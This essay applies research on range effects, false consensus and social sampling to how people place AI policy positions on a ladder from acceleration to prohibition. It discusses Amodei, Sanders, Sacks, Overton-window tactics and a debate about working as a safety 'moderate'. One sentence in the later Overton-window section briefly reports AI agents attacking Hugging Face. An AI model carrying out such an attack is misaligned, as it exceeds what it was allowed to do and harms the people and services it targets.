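Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested whether the range of options affects what people choose. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Itamar Simonson asked people to choose between products that differed on two qualities, such as price and performance. Some people saw two products, and others saw the same two plus a third at one end of the range, which made one of the original products the middle option. A larger share of people tended to choose a product when it became the middle option, which Simonson called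 the compromise effect.

The best-known numbers come from a later paper by Simonson and Amos Tversky, *Choice in Context* (1992). When they offered people two Minolta cameras, at about $170 and $240, half chose each. When they offered another group those two and a third at about $470, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Among people who chose one of the original two, the $240 model's share rose from 50% to 72%. If each buyer had a fixed ranking of the cameras, adding a third could have taken buyers from the $240 model but could not have given it more.

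This preference for the middle may be partly sensible. A shopper who knows nothing about cameras can reasonably guess that a shop stocks a range to suit its customers, and that the middle camera suits an ordinary customer. The guess is much less reasonable in politics, where the person describing the range often wants people to choose the middle. Simonson also found that the effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others, as many people in public arguments about AI policy do.

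An added extreme doesn't always help the middle option. Simonson and Tversky found that for some products people avoided only one end of the range. In the related attraction effect, adding a clearly worse version of an option increases that option's share. Frederick, Lee and Baskin found in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that this effect largely disappeared when people saw or experienced the options instead of reading columns of numbers. Most people encounter rival AI policies in speeches and headlines, so the effect found with cameras may be weaker for those policies.

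A second line of research bears more directly on what people think is normal. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, in *Response Scales* (1985), asked German adults how much television they watched each day. One group chose from answers ranging from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's answers ranged from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". In the first group, 16.2% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% in the second.

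The people in the two groups presumably watched about the same amount. Few people know exactly how much they watch, and Schwarz and colleagues concluded that participants took the middle of the scale to be the typical viewer and estimated from there. Those who saw the low scale also rated television as more important in their own lives, apparently because their answer was near the top. So the range changed both the number people gave and how unusual they thought they were. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) repeated the study across 36 samples and found an effect about as large as the original.

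A survey about AI could easily do the same thing. If the options for the chance of extinction ran from "less than 0.1%" to "more than 5%", a person who vaguely felt that the risk was real but not overwhelming might pick 1%. If they ran from "less than 5%" to "more than 80%", the same person might pick 30%. The options could influence answers about extinction more than answers about television, because people have some memory of what they watched last night but nothing similar on which to base an estimate of extinction.

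### Who sets the bounds in AI policy

In October 2023 Amodei went on the Logan Bartlett podcast to explain Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, safety commitments the company had written for itself. He described one extreme as building and releasing AI as fast as possible. The other was to stop building it, either indefinitely "or for some specified period of time". He had some sympathy with the second view, but said "that extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either".

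On the ladder, those bounds are steps 1 and 4, with a midpoint of 2.5, and the Responsible Scaling Policy belongs on step 2. If the far end had been prohibition, the midpoint would have been 3 and a voluntary policy would have been clearly on the permissive side. The description also called both an indefinite halt and a pause "extreme", which makes the pause sound as drastic as the halt. An indefinite halt would give up the benefits of AI for as long as it lasted, while the open letter of that March had asked for a pause of at least six months.

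Amodei did have a reason for rejecting a pause, which he gave in the essay of September 2026. He wrote that slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023 because there was so little to do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous systems. Current models, by contrast, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. Critics can dispute this argument, for instance by saying that governments could have used the time to write laws. But it concerns what a pause would achieve, so its strength doesn't depend on whether anyone calls a pause extreme.

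By the autumn of 2026 the range of positions had changed. On September 3, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which followed later that month, would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

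The ban puts the bill on step 5. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, which is step 4. After that, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, which is close to step 3. Cappelletti described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, but some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it, so people inside the industry hold this view too.

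Amodei's plan of November 2026 is on step 3, because the government could block training runs or releases. It also includes a little of step 4. VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that the plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

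David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape to protect themselves from competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote the reasoning that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb. Sacks also thought they would not work for the many small, customised models that other businesses use. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

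Sacks fits step 2 better than step 1, which is at the opposite end from Sanders. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the two companies to slow down by themselves. Instead of an approval regime, he wanted to discipline the industry through product liability, which lets people sue a company after its product harms them. The ladder has no step for this, because companies would still be subject to the law but wouldn't need permission in advance. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes a still milder remark from October, when Sacks wrote that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He objected that the bill's threshold, a given amount of computing power used in training, would in time catch most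 of Silicon Valley.

With Sacks on step 2 and the Sanders–Casar ban on step 5, the midpoint is 3.5, slightly stricter than Amodei's plan on step 3. If the ban had never been proposed, Amodei's plan would be the strict extreme and the midpoint would fall to 2.5. That might mean mandatory tests for a few of the largest companies, which Sacks came close to accepting. Between Amodei and supporters of the ban, the midpoint is step 4, and the same plan is the permissive extreme.

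Amodei also has critics on more than one side, and people in that position often take it as a sign that they have got the balance right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with several of Amodei's proposals, including that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "still woefully inadequate", and doubts that careful engineering with moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Sacks and Mowshowitz could both be right, because a law could burden small firms and also fail to stop a dangerous system. A plan criticised from both sides may therefore be bad in two ways.

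*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) is about who gets to decide the pace of AI development, rather than how fast it should be. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, and calls the present race among unencumbered companies a recipe for the worst outcomes. But Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf and Sacks both distrust Anthropic's influence over the rules, though Karpf wants society to constrain the companies and Sacks fears the constraints. Placing them on a line from fast to slow would put them far apart and hide the distrust they share.

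### Moving the bounds on purpose

If people choose the middle of whatever range they see, an advocate has a reason to stretch the range. If one end is b, an advocate who wants the midpoint to be x can claim 2x − b. For example, if an opponent says that the chance of extinction is 10% and the advocate believes it is 30%, claiming 50% puts the midpoint at 30%. The opponent can then lower their claim to zero, and the advocate has to claim 60% to bring the midpoint back to 30%. By then neither is reporting what they believe, and an honest person who states an estimate between theirs doesn't move the midpoint.

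The median is much harder to manipulate in this way. Someone whose estimate is already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. Adding more people with high estimates can still raise it, as the two extra names at 90% did for Alexander's list.

The Overton window, named after the policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of policies that the public and politicians regard as acceptable at a given time. Advocates sometimes argue that demanding something outside the window will make a milder demand look reasonable. On this theory, a campaign to ban superintelligence would help a bill for mandatory testing even if the ban had no chance of passing.

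A related idea is the radical flank, the part of a movement that makes more extreme demands or uses more extreme tactics than the rest. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested its effect in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, people read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement. Some also read about a second group in the same movement. When the second group was radical, people supported the moderate group more, although its description was the same. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and people identified with it more.

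But the effect came from radical tactics and not from a radical agenda, whereas the Overton theory is mostly about demands. The experiments suggest that peaceful moderates may gain when other activists destroy property, but they give little reason to think that a senator who proposes a ban through ordinary legislation makes a testing bill more popular. The participants also read descriptions that clearly separated the two groups, and the experiments measured their support for the moderates, not whether that support would help pass a law in Congress.

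Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, thinks the Overton window is a misleading metaphor because it leaves out the ways a radical proposal can backfire. Officials have little time and rely on signs of credibility, so if they associate AI safety with its strangest idea, they may dismiss the sensible proposals too. Levin said that people in Washington regularly brought up "bombing datacenters", a reference to a 2023 article in which Yudkowsky said that governments should be willing to use force to enforce a ban. The phrase sometimes seemed to make milder ideas look reasonable, but people also took it as evidence that the doomers were not worth listening to.

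Levin preferred a ratchet, in which small reforms make later ones easier. Levin's example was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on their largest models. The order gave officials the legal authority and experience to handle this information, and a later government could expand an existing office more easily than create one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows that small reforms, though easier to win, can also be easy to undo.

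Another person with experience of Washington disputed Levin's account of what annoys officials. They had asked 20 to 40 policymakers what made meetings a waste of time, and none had complained about radical ideas. The policymakers disliked visitors who were badly informed, rude or ignorant of how laws get made. The survey was informal, and policymakers may have been too polite to call their visitor's friends extremists. Levin replied that complaints about radical ideas and about poorly prepared visitors are connected, since an unfamiliar proposal takes more skill to explain and usually needs a more complicated procedure to enact.

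David Manheim, whose objection is more general, accepts that some ideas are easier to voice than others and that this changes over time, but doubts that anyone can steer the change. Steering it would require predicting how allies, opponents and journalists will react, and how they will then react to one another. Different audiences also have different Overton windows. Some activists who said "Defund the police" in 2020 hoped to make smaller reforms look moderate. Their opponents attached the slogan to politicians who had never supported it, and by Manheim's account the association hurt the smaller reforms.

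Manheim makes the same complaint about caution. For years, many people who worried about extinction talked publicly about milder problems because they expected the stronger claim to sound absurd. Then AI improved suddenly, prominent outsiders began to talk about extinction, and the cautious people found that their public statements were weaker than their beliefs. Manheim concludes that it is usually better to say what one thinks is true, but admits that this is an explanation made in hindsight, the sort of evidence Manheim warns against.

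On 3 September 2026, Senator Sanders called for a ban, and on 12 September Amodei called for slower development. Sanders may have shifted the Overton window and made it safe for Amodei to speak, but the timing and the plausibility of that explanation aren't enough to establish it. Amodei gave other reasons, the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and the speed at which AI was improving AI, and both would have been just as pressing without Sanders's speech.

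## Why people place themselves near the centre

Advocates sometimes stretch the range of opinion on purpose, but most people infer the range from the views they happen to hear. In self-centred calibration, a person notices where their own view falls among those of the people they meet, and assumes it falls in about the same place in the country as a whole.

Suppose Daniel is an engineer at an AI company and Ruth organises protests against it. They live in the same imaginary country, where opinion on the policy ladder splits as follows.

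| Preferred policy | All adults | Daniel's circle | Ruth's circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Speed up | 8% | 25% | 2% |
| 2. Leave safety to the companies | 20% | 45% | 8% |
| 3. Testing by law | 32% | 20% | 20% |
| 4. Pause | 28% | 8% | 45% |
| 5. Prohibit superintelligence | 12% | 2% | 25% |

Daniel favours step 2. In his circle, 25% of people want something looser and 30% want something stricter, so he feels like a centrist. Among all adults, 8% want something looser and 72% want something stricter. Ruth favours step 4 and also feels like a centrist, because 30% of her circle want something looser and 25% want something stricter. Among all adults, those figures are 60% looser and 12% stricter. Both are sincere, and both are right about the people they know. The median adult favours step 3, which is stricter than what 70% of Daniel's circle want and looser than what 70% of Ruth's circle want.

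Meeting more people wouldn't help Daniel if he met them in the same way. A supporter of step 1 is about 19 times as likely as a supporter of step 5 to turn up in his circle, whether the circle has 20 people or 2,000. His circle also affects which ideas sound extreme to him. Two in five adults want a pause or a ban, but only one in ten of the people he knows do, so he could easily think a pause is a fringe idea.

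This habit puts people near the centre only if they roughly resemble their friends, as most do. If one of Daniel's colleagues favours step 3, 70% of the circle is looser than she is and 10% is stricter, so she will feel like the cautious one at work even though she agrees with the median adult.

This account is right only if social circles are sorted by opinion, people treat their own circle as evidence about everyone else, and they don't correct for the sorting. Psychologists and economists have studied all three conditions, though mostly on topics unrelated to AI.

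### The false consensus effect

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still get their course credit. After deciding, they guessed what percentage of other students would agree. Those who had agreed guessed 62% on average, and those who had refused guessed 33%.

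The false consensus effect is this difference between the two groups. It doesn't mean that everybody overestimates how many people are like them. The students who agreed to wear the board guessed almost exactly right on average, since 60% of all the students agreed.

The effect was especially strong for forecasts. In another of the studies, 80 students answered 34 questions about themselves and guessed how other students would answer. Those who expected a woman to join the US Supreme Court within ten years thought that 63% of students expected the same, while those who didn't expect it said 35%. For everyday activities, such as playing tennis, students' estimates didn't reliably differ with their own answers, perhaps because people can see who plays tennis. Much of the AI debate involves forecasts, and people can't see what others forecast until they are told.

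Ross and colleagues also asked students to judge the character of someone who wore the board and someone who refused. Students who had themselves refused drew much stronger conclusions about the wearer's personality than about the refuser's, while those who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. Daniel might similarly attribute a pause supporter's view to an anxious temperament and his own to the facts.

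Ross and colleagues suggested several causes. People mix with others like themselves, and they find it easier to imagine the choice they would make than the opposite one. They also fill in missing details differently. A student who pictured being laughed at would refuse and would expect others to refuse too. The word "pause" leaves out at least as many details. One person may picture a six-month break in training and another may picture police raids on data centres. Each guesses how the public would feel about the policy they have in mind, so they could disagree about public opinion even if they had the same friends.

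### Is it a mistake to generalise from oneself?

In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes replied that the students may have been reasoning well. Each student's own decision was evidence about what other students would decide, because each was a member of the student body. Common behaviour is more likely to show up in any one person, so seeing a behaviour in one person makes it more likely that the behaviour is common. Dawes (1999) complained that some professional researchers still missed this point.

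The standard illustration is an urn of blue and red chips in which every possible mixture is equally likely. After n draws, of which k are blue, the best estimate of the share of blue chips is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Drawing one blue chip therefore raises the estimate from 50% to 67%, and drawing one red chip lowers it to 33%. Likewise, a student who knew only their own decision should guess that 67% of students would wear the board if they had agreed to wear it themselves, and 33% if they had refused. The students' actual guesses averaged 62% and 33%.

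So the gap that Ross and colleagues found is roughly what careful reasoning would produce in people with no other information. But by the same formula, a person's own choice should count for less as they learn about other people's. If 20 strangers have all agreed to wear the board, a student who refuses should estimate that 91% of people would agree, and a student who agrees should estimate only slightly more, 96%.

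Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, tested this by describing the sandwich-board experiment to 222 students and asking them to imagine meeting one participant, then three, then 20, all of whom had agreed to wear the board. The students' estimates of how many people would agree rose, but not nearly enough. After imagining 20 people who had agreed, students who would have worn the board themselves guessed 67%, and those who would have refused guessed 52%. That 15-point gap is over three times what the formula allows.

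Warnings didn't help much either. In another experiment, 122 students said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and guessed what percentage of adults would agree. Some students read an explanation of the bias first, some saw the correct figure after each guess, and some got both. For all 40 statements, the students who agreed gave a higher average guess than those who disagreed, and none of the treatments reliably narrowed the gap. Seeing the correct figures did reduce the average error, from about 22 percentage points to about 19.

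When Krueger and Clement showed 97 students how a randomly chosen stranger had answered a question, the students expected the stranger to overestimate how many people shared that answer. Yet in their own estimates, the students gave their own answer more than twice as much weight as the stranger's.

Dawes was right that generalising from oneself is better than having nothing to go on. In the experiment with 40 statements, students had only a slight idea of which statements were popular, and almost all their accuracy came from their own answers. But people with unusual opinions generalised from themselves just as much as typical people did, so they made the worst errors. Daniel has good reason to think that his opinions about AI are unusual, because he chose to build it and an AI company chose him. Dawes's formula treats a person as a random draw from the population, and Daniel knows that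 he isn't one. His 20 closest friends aren't equivalent to 20 strangers either, since some became his friends because they agreed with him.

### Friends as a sample of the country

Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to associate with each other homophily. It arises because people seek out others like themselves and also adopt the opinions of those around them. The second cause complicates Daniel's case, since his views may have moved to the middle of his circle during his five years at the company. Safety researchers who work closely with company staff are subject to the same influence.

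Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2012), in *Social sampling explains apparent biases in judgments of social environments*, studied how people use what they know about their own circle to judge the whole country. They asked 1,646 people in a representative Dutch panel about ten features of their lives, including income, health problems and number of friends. The participants also estimated how each feature was distributed across the Dutch population and, three months later, among the people they knew. Because the panel represented the country, accurate descriptions of the participants' circles should, on average, have roughly matched the country. They did, and for all ten features the average description of a circle was closer to the actual national distribution than the average estimate of the country itself.

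People therefore seem to know their own acquaintances quite well. Some pollsters use this knowledge. Olsson, Galesic and Bruine de Bruin report in *Social Sampling for Judgments and Predictions of Societal Trends* that asking people how their social circles will vote predicts elections better than asking how they will vote themselves.

To explain the errors about the country, Galesic and colleagues proposed that people start from their circle and flatten it. With five categories, the average share is 20%, and a person's estimate for any category is

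20% + s × (share in the circle − 20%),

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the circle's shape survives. Galesic and colleagues used 0.5. In Daniel's circle 45% favour step 2, so he would guess that 32.5% of adults do. His estimates for the five steps would be 22.5%, 32.5%, 20%, 14% and 11%. He would think that 45% of adults are stricter than he is, which is better than the 30% in his circle but a long way from the true 72%. He would also still put the median adult on step 2, with himself. Flattening makes his picture of the country less lopsided, but it moves every share towards 20% whatever the truth is.

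A competing explanation for some of the flattening doesn't involve friends. The Psychonomic Society's *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels* describes a general tendency to overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones. This tendency would affect Daniel and Ruth alike, so it can't explain why their guesses differ.

Researchers disagree about how far people allow for having unusual friends. In *Beware of samples!* (2000), Fiedler argued that people cannot notice how a sample came about and correct for it. The students who ignored Krueger and Clement's warning fit that view. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp were more optimistic in *A Sampling Model of Social Judgment* (2018), which assumed that people judging the country leave out the friends most like themselves. In *People Discount Digital Social Information in Social Sampling* (2024), Hecht, Pachur and Schulze found that people give online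 contacts less weight than offline ones when they judge how common something is. This may protect someone who only reads about AI online, but it helps people in the AI safety movement less, because their friends and online contacts are often the same people.

If everyone's error came from judging by the people they know, the errors might cancel out. In an example from Data Colada, a blog about research methods, 42% of people had bought laundry detergent. Buyers guessed that 69% of others had bought it, and non-buyers guessed 29%. Weighted by the size of the two groups, the guesses average 46%, close to the actual figure.

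But some errors skew everyone's estimates in the same direction. *Beyond the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Palermo, Loreto and Cimini, 2026) describes a computer model of people who belong to one of two groups and form their idea of society by repeatedly averaging their contacts' beliefs. In one run, the two groups were the same size, but members of one had about ten contacts within their group and members of the other had about five. The average person came to believe that the better-connected group made up 63% of the population. When Palermo and colleagues applied the model to surveys in Germany, the US and South Korea about habits such as smoking, it matched people's average misperceptions better than the makeup of their immediate circles did.

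People who talk about AI all day are probably better connected to each other than people who seldom think about it. If the model is right, even outsiders who disagree with them could overestimate how many of them there are, and averaging everyone's impressions wouldn't remove the error.

### Where people think they rank by income

The closest measured parallel to Daniel's mistake is people misjudging how their income ranks against others'. Researchers can check these judgements because they can look up or calculate each person's true rank.

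Cruces, Pérez Truglia and Tetaz (2012), in *Biased Perceptions of Income Distribution and Preferences for Redistribution*, surveyed 1,100 households in Greater Buenos Aires. Interviewers told people that Argentina had 10 million households and asked how many had a lower income than theirs. Nearly half of respondents placed their household in the middle fifth of the country. Only 15% placed themselves in the correct tenth, while 55% placed themselves too low and 30% too high. On a scale from 1 to 10, the poorest fifth gave themselves an average of 4.6 and the richest fifth 6.5.

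To check whether people choose the middle simply because they have no idea where they stand, Cruces and colleagues asked another 302 people how sure they were of their answers. Those who chose the middle were about as confident as everyone else.

They also tested whether people were generalising from those around them. Among households with the same national rank, those that ranked higher within their own part of the city also thought they ranked higher in the country. Once the researchers accounted for local rank, true national rank added almost nothing to their ability to predict people's guesses. Local rank was less closely tied to the guesses of people who said they had friends and co-workers from every social class. These results are what we would expect from self-centred calibration, although a person's neighbourhood is only a rough stand-in for the people they know.

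Random mistakes could partly explain why people place themselves near the centre, since the richest person in a country can only guess their rank too low and the poorest only too high. Hvidberg, Kreiner and Stantcheva (2022), in *Social Positions and Fairness Views on Inequality*, ruled this out as the main explanation by matching the answers of 9,415 Danes in their late forties to tax records. Most people knew their own income well but misjudged other people's. High earners overestimated what others earned, and low earners underestimated it. Danes in the top 5% for their age overestimated the income needed to be in that group by 50%.

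Being around people wasn't enough to learn what they earned. Danes at the 20th percentile within their line of work placed themselves above the 40th on average. People at the 20th percentile of their municipality made a smaller error. Guesses were more accurate where pay was less secret, as in public-sector jobs. Daniel might likewise misjudge his colleagues if they rarely say what they think about regulation.

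Both teams also told a randomly chosen group of participants their true rank. In Argentina, people who learned that they were poorer than they had thought wanted more redistribution than similar people who hadn't been told. Those who learned that they were richer didn't change their views. In Denmark, people who learned their rank judged income differences as more unfair, but they still thought differences among co-workers and among people with the same education were the most unfair. Hvidberg and colleagues also mention a study in which people who learned that they ranked lower than they had thought wanted less redistribution. So learning one's rank can change opinions, but not always in the same direction. Both teams measured the change during the same survey, before it had time to fade.

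The comparison with AI fails here. Learning that you are poorer than you thought changes what you can expect a tax policy to do for you, but if Daniel learned that 72% of adults were stricter than he is, that would not change how dangerous AI is.

### People who feel outnumbered

Some studies find the reverse, called false uniqueness, in which people who hold a view give lower estimates of how common it is than people who reject it. Galesic and colleagues (2018) showed how the same mental process could produce both effects. Suppose 60% of a country votes for a red party and the rest for a blue one. If friendships follow politics closely, 72% of a red voter's friends might be red, compared with 42% of a blue voter's. When asked how many people vote red, both voters leave out some of the friends most like themselves and also forget a few red voters. The red voter then guesses 62% and the blue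 voter 42%, which is false consensus because the red voter's guess is higher.

If friendships barely follow politics, the red voter's circle might be 63% red and the blue voter's 56%. With the same omissions, the red voter then guesses 53% and the blue voter 56%, so the red voter now gives the lower estimate of how common red voters are.

Galesic and colleagues tested the idea on 50 Americans and 50 Germans, asking about ten characteristics. The Americans showed false consensus on six and false uniqueness on four, while the Germans showed false consensus on only two. In both countries, false consensus tended to be stronger for characteristics on which friends were more alike. The samples were small, but the results show that false consensus isn't automatic. In another of their experiments, the size of the effect depended on whether people estimated the share who were like them or the share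 who weren't, so a survey's wording can create some of it.

The members of a group can also all misjudge the group's views in the same direction, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. It often happens because people hide what they think but assume that other people's silence reflects their real views. In a 2022 study by Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but on average Americans guessed that only 37% to 43% did.

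Pluralistic ignorance and false consensus can occur together. When the sandwich board said "Eat at Joe's", 70% of the Stanford students agreed to wear it. Those who agreed estimated that 61% would agree, while those who refused estimated 43%. Both estimates were too low, which fits pluralistic ignorance, and each group thought its own choice was more common than the other group did, which is false consensus. People who worry about AI could underestimate their numbers in the same way. According to David Manheim, they spent years talking publicly about milder problems because extinction sounded absurd. Each of them would have heard the others' cautious statements and concluded that few people shared their fear of extinction.

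Other people insist that they are in a minority. Scott Alexander's 2013 essay *All Debates Are Bravery Debates* describes arguments in which each side presents itself as bravely defying a powerful orthodoxy. This can come from the same habit as claiming the centre, which is judging one's position against whoever is nearby. Daniel's colleague on step 3 is outnumbered at work, and if she assumes that the rest of the world resembles her office, she will think it takes courage to hold the median adult's opinion. Ruth can make both claims in one day, calling herself a moderate at a meeting of protesters and a rebel outside Daniel's office.

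### Applying the evidence to opinions about AI

None of the experiments described here asked people where they stood on AI, so applying the results to Daniel and Ruth is an extrapolation. Still, there are reasons to expect strong effects. People who work on AI often live near each other and read the same things. They disagree largely about forecasts, the kind of belief for which Ross and colleagues found the largest differences, and about policies so vague that each person can imagine them differently.

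But professionals also read surveys and know that their jobs are unusual, so they may correct their guesses more than students did. Many other adults have no settled opinion about a pause, and their answers depend on how the question is worded, so it is hard to say how far off a guess about public opinion is.

A fairly simple, direct test would be to ask AI company staff, activists and a sample of adults which of the five steps they favour, how their acquaintances divide among the steps, and how they think the country divides, then compare the last answer with a good poll. If self-centred calibration is the cause, people's guesses about the country should lean towards the views of their own circles, and people with more varied circles should guess more accurately. If company staff and activists all made the same mistake, news coverage or pluralistic ignorance would be a likelier cause than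 their choice of friends.

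## Whether working with AI companies helps or harms a moderate's judgement

If people judge what is normal by those around them, safety researchers who work closely with AI company staff should drift towards the staff's views. Buck Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, a safety organisation outside the companies, agrees that this happens. But in his 2025 LessWrong post *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he argued that such work also greatly benefits a person's judgement.

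Shlegeris divided people who worry about extinction by what they work on. "Radicals", such as Pause AI campaigners and MIRI staff, push for costly restrictions on AI development. "Moderates" like himself look for precautions that a company could take on a small safety budget, and try to persuade the company to increase that budget slightly.

In Shlegeris's account, the advantage comes from the audience. Company staff know how the systems work and what happens inside the laboratories, so if he bluffs, they notice and think less of him. They can challenge a single step of an argument, and when they aren't persuaded, he can look for better evidence. Sometimes they know something he doesn't, and he changes his mind. He also asks for specific things, so he can see whether anybody does them. Campaigners mostly talk to officials and the public, who know less about AI, have little time to think about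 it, reward confidence and rarely catch a weak argument. Shlegeris thought the effect was big, and that many radicals had become sloppy and repeated their side's slogans.

He wrote that good conditions for thinking "aren't in themselves strong reasons" to believe that moderates have the right overall strategy. He also thought that working inside an AI company carried substantial risks for a person's judgement. He admitted that he had mostly treated "being a moderate" and "working with company staff" as the same thing, although a person could campaign for very mild regulations without working with anyone at an AI company.

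A Pause AI volunteer replied that the description of radicals didn't match their experience. One recent campaign had been about specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, and the campaigners had considered how its staff would feel. But the volunteer had struggled to get people at the leading laboratories into two-way conversations, the kind Shlegeris says he benefits from.

An informed audience can punish only the mistakes it detects. Company engineers will quickly spot a false claim about how their models are trained, but they are much less able to check a claim about what a superintelligence would do, because nobody has one to examine.

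### Moderate beliefs and moderate strategies

Yudkowsky answered by citing two moderates from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, who he thought had been badly wrong. Ajeya Cotra's forecast had put the median date for AGI around 2050, and Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have told these moderates from the reliable ones in advance. His explanation was that moderates are selected for agreeable opinions, and he thought they call anyone who follows the evidence elsewhere an extremist. He allowed that some people love being extremists, and gave Yampolskiy as an example.

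One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky attacked moderate beliefs, while Shlegeris defended moderate strategies. The commenter, for example, held many political opinions outside the Overton window but voted for whichever party seemed less bad. Shlegeris may be similar. Another commenter doubted that his beliefs were moderate, since they include making deals with misaligned AIs to get useful work out of them. Conversely, a third commenter imagined a Pause AI donor who tries hard to understand Anthropic's supporters and wants them to think the donor well informed. That donor would get several of the same benefits as Shlegeris while funding a radical campaign.

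Shlegeris added that his argument had little to do with 2020, when Cotra's report came out, because hardly anyone was yet asking the companies for specific safety measures. So Yudkowsky's examples don't refute the post, but they do raise a fair question about how people come to hold moderate beliefs. Paul Graham (2019) distinguished intentional moderates, who have to move with the median opinion to stay moderate, from accidental ones, who choose each answer independently and happen to end up near the middle. Yudkowsky was accusing Open Philanthropy of intentional moderation, but nobody can tell from the 2050 date alone which kind it was.

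A person's strategy also affects which beliefs they say aloud, which makes beliefs and strategies hard to separate in practice. In December 2025 Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asking insiders for evidence against his account. In reply, a commenter recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by people close to OpenPhil who wanted to take early AGI seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved with, but not that it was dangerous. Outsiders would have mistaken their silence for a moderate belief, and some presumably adopted that belief.

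### Who supplies the feedback

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objected to dividing people into moderates and radicals. He thought this could mislead in much the same way as sorting people by whether their beliefs sound crazy, which would group truth-seeking nonconformists with people who are actually crazy. He also noticed that nearly all of the advantages listed for moderates apply even more strongly to physicists, yet nobody concludes that people worried about AI should study physics instead. He suggested that moderates might get good feedback because their questions are easier and matter less, like the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

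A defender of the post replied that moderates and radicals are trying to answer much the same questions. The response was that finding a cheap precaution for a company is very different from working out how to change the governance of AI, and much easier. The defender partly retracted the claim, but maintained that both groups need to know why AI is dangerous and how fast it will improve. This narrower claim seems right. If arguing with experts makes Shlegeris better at answering those shared questions, that is an advantage, but it doesn't show which of the two jobs is more worth doing.

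A subtler objection was that the feedback reflects company staff's interpretation of reality, so moderates learn to rely on assumptions the staff don't question and to accept limits the staff regard as fixed. Suppose everyone at a company assumes that a six-month delay is commercially impossible. They will give a visiting researcher expert criticism of every plan that avoids a delay, but they won't question whether a delay is possible. Shlegeris and this critic could both be right, since the same conversations may improve the steps of an argument without testing its premises.

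Another commenter worried that technical people demand the wrong kind of rigour. In this commenter's account, when someone argues that superintelligence could cause extinction, a specialist finds one shaky detail, decides that the speaker doesn't know the subject, and goes back to smaller questions. Others answered that people on LessWrong habitually neglect details, and that solutions depend on getting details right. A commenter with experience at OpenAI thought both sides overestimated the importance of technical knowledge, because big decisions in a company, such as whether to replace the chief executive, depend mostly on alliances and broad intuitions. On this view, an insider who wants major changes loses many of the advantages that Shlegeris described.

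Friendship may distort judgement more than argument does. One critic suggested that friendship is the main cause of regulatory capture, because people struggle to see their friends as doing harm. The critic compared moderates to right-leaning Supreme Court justices, who supposedly move left as they age because their friends in Washington are on the left. The reply was that moderates mostly meet safety researchers, who aren't generally the ones doing harm, although those researchers may have been influenced by their colleagues. The critic accepted this as a fair point. Friendship hasn't stopped Shlegeris from criticising the companies. His post describes them as full of intelligent and often well-meaning people, but also as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world" through ignorance, greed and personal ambition.

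Many moderates can't write like that, because they have relationships to protect. Shlegeris agreed that this was a real drawback, but thought it harmed the group's thinking more than his own, since he could say harsh things in private. Everyone outside those conversations hears only the guarded version.

Several commenters disliked the word "radical", which they thought implied that the risk had been overestimated. If everyone agreed that AI was about to kill them, few would call stopping it radical. The commenters suggested names such as "marginalists" and "revolutionaries". The label is accurate in Shlegeris's sense, since a ban would change a great deal however good the reasons for it. But readers also hear "moderate" as praise, and his argument would have worked just as well without the word.

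### Testing the main example

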